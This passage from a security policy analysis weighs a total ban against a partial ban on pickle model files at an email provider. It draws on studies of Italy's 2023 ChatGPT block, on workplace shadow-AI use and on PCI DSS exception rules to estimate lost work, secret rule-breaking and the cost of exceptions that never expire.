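It is more useful to work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. If engineers think a 1.25% chance of a production incident is implausible given the gate's design, they don't need to agree whether the true figure is 0.2% or 0.4%. If they can't rule out 1.25%, the provider could pay an outside team to attack the gate before making the decision.

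An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. The partial ban's expected production loss is only $60,000 a year, but a small company might not survive losing $20 million. Using NIST's idea of risk tolerance, the provider could first reject any policy that leaves more than, say, a 0.5% chance of a production incident, and then choose the cheapest of those that remain. In the original example, this would rule out scanning alone, however much money it saved.

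### The cost of lost work

Lost work is the largest cost of the total ban and the hardest to estimate. The company would lose the $300,000 in the example if 40 researchers, who each cost it $150,000 a year, lost 5% of their time.

Published measurements from 2025 and 2026, such as PickleBall's loading times and OpenAI's monitoring costs, mostly concern computers rather than people's time. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested security measures on a pedestrian-detection system and examined the trade-off with the system's performance. Such figures can help the provider estimate C, but they don't show how many hours researchers spend converting files or waiting for approval.

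The closest evidence on lost work comes from Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

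*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer period, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. It compared Italian developers with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 GitHub users in all. It estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. The paper notes that later work by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which compared only the four days on either side of the ban's start, found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output.

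These findings would lead to different decisions about pickle. Two days at half output equal one lost working day per researcher, or about $26,000 for the provider's team if a year has 230 working days. The total ban would then cost about $146,000, the least of the three policies. A lasting 6.4% loss would cost $384,000 a year and bring the total ban to $504,000, making it the most expensive.

Neither number is a good estimate of the effect of banning pickle. ChatGPT helps with many kinds of work, while pickle is a file format with a ready substitute for most models. Much of the disruption from a pickle ban might therefore end once researchers had changed their scripts. On the other hand, the Italian ban was incomplete. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard.

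The provider could get a better estimate from a trial in which, say, five researchers work without pickle for a month and record the time they lose. Losing two hours in a 40-hour week would match the 5% in the example. The provider should count the first week separately, because the time spent rewriting old scripts won't recur.

### A total ban or a partial one

In September 2025, Trail of Bits advised people to avoid pickle entirely and prefer safer formats such as safetensors. It had experience with scanning, since the same post announced improvements to its own pickle scanner. Under a total ban, nobody has to decide which functions are safe, keep a scanner up to date or review its false alarms. The ban is also easy to check, since any pickle on a company machine breaks it. It protects development too, where an intruder may find customers' data and unreleased models. The ban should become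 easier to follow as more public models become available in safetensors.

A total ban also suits companies that lack the staff to run a more complicated policy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews conducted for Microsoft with people at 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. The interviews are old and were more about attacks on models than file formats, but a company without those tools or staff would probably struggle to maintain a promotion gate, a restricted loader and a set of isolated machines.

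NVIDIA argues for a partial ban because researchers run many experiments for each model they release. If the mail provider's team saves 200 experimental models for every filter that reaches production, a partial ban requires the team to convert one file, while a total ban affects all 200. Some of the 200 will be old models or contain objects that safetensors can't store, and those might take days to rework for an experiment that the team then abandons. Under a partial ban, the team does that work only for models that customers will depend on.

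Siva Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument about security rules in general. They suggest basing guidance on the "security consequence" of each use. For example, a programmer shouldn't use an outdated random-number function to protect secrets but may use it to number the programs running on a computer. This supports a partial ban only up to a point, because a weak number for a running program does little harm elsewhere, while code from a pickle can reach anything the researcher can access.

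NVIDIA agrees with Trail of Bits that avoiding pickles entirely would be ideal, and Trail of Bits maintains a tool for people who still need them. They disagree about whether the extra safety in development is worth the lost work, and neither has published an estimate of either the safety benefit or the amount of work lost.

For the mail provider, the partial ban seems the better choice as long as the machines that load pickles hold no customer mail and no valuable weights. If the provider can't arrange that, Trail of Bits' advice is better. In either case, the provider could require safetensors for new projects, where the format is easy to adopt, and limit pickle to existing work that depends on it.

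### Bans and unapproved tools

A common objection to strict bans is that people will break them in secret. Studies of workplace use of generative AI give this some support, though they concern chatbots and coding assistants, not file formats.

In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of them admitted to using it secretly. Three participants used it on personal laptops to keep it off company machines. One participant, who sometimes had other employees reporting to them, had ignored such use several times because it seemed to improve the work.

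The sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Even for eight people chosen at random, five admissions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. These professionals also had an unusually strong reason to break the rule, because the tools let them do tasks they otherwise couldn't do. A researcher who prefers pickle to safetensors gives up much less by complying, though one who can't reproduce an old result without pickle may be closer to the professionals' position.

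Larger surveys show that people often break rules on AI, but they don't show that bans cause this. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The figures don't separate companies that banned AI from those that only restricted it. The paper also mentions Samsung, where employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot before the company banned generative AI tools in 2023.

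The Italian ban is better evidence of cause and effect, because it began suddenly and for everyone in the country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that it significantly increased the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. A company has more control over its employees' work machines than a government has over its citizens' machines, but it can't see what employees do on their own laptops.

Secret use would make the total ban less effective than the cost comparison assumes. If there is no chance of a development incident under the total ban, it becomes cheaper than the partial ban when the loss from such an incident exceeds $4.8 million. If secret use leaves a 1% chance per year, that threshold rises to $6 million, and at 3% it rises to $12 million. At 5%, the total ban protects development no better than the partial one, so no development loss would be large enough to justify it.

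A malicious pickle on a researcher's personal laptop can't steal customers' mail if the laptop has neither the mail nor a way to reach it. It becomes dangerous if the researcher copies data onto the laptop or logs in to the company's systems from it. The provider should therefore refuse connections from personal machines under either policy. It could also offer an isolated company machine for opening pickles, since a researcher who can get access to that machine within an hour has less reason to use a personal laptop.

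### Keeping exceptions temporary

The opposite worry is that an organisation will grant exceptions and never withdraw them. Nobody seems to have measured directly how often this happens. Nearly all the public model repositories that adopted safetensors kept their old PyTorch files, but this is weak evidence, because keeping a file takes almost no effort and a company has someone who can review its exceptions.

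The old filter shows how a temporary exception can become permanent even if everyone acts sensibly. Rewriting the filter would cost $60,000. Keeping it costs $20,000 a year, including the $15,000 expected loss and $5,000 to maintain the virtual machine. At each yearly review, the owner compares $60,000 now with $20,000 for one more year and renews the exception. After six years, the provider's total expected cost is $120,000, twice the cost of the rewrite.

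A better comparison covers the filter's expected remaining life. If the provider will retire it within three years, keeping it costs no more than rewriting it. If nobody can give a retirement date, the provider should assume a longer life and pay for the rewrite. The owner should also record the retirement date promised at each review, because if retirement has been two years away for the past four years, the latest date is probably wrong too.

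Exceptions accumulate too, and each one needs its own controls and review. If the provider grants n new exceptions a year and renews a share r of the existing ones, the total settles at n / (1 − r). With ten new exceptions a year, the total settles at 20 if the provider renews half of the old ones and at 100 if it renews 90%.

PCI DSS requires an assessor to evaluate every compensating control thoroughly each year. The company must also have a process to keep the control effective between assessments, and must use a standard worksheet to record the constraint, the added risk and how it tested the control. An appendix that applies only to some companies requires a yearly review of hardware and software and a plan to fix or replace whatever no longer meets the requirements.

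The provider should build the expiry date into the system, because a date in a document does nothing if nobody reads it. The gate could sign the old filter's file for only twelve months, after which production would not load it. Stopping the filter without warning would let spam through, so the owner should get reminders well before the date, and engineers should test a backup filter in advance. Renewal should require new approval from someone who did not design the controls, along with a current price for the rewrite.
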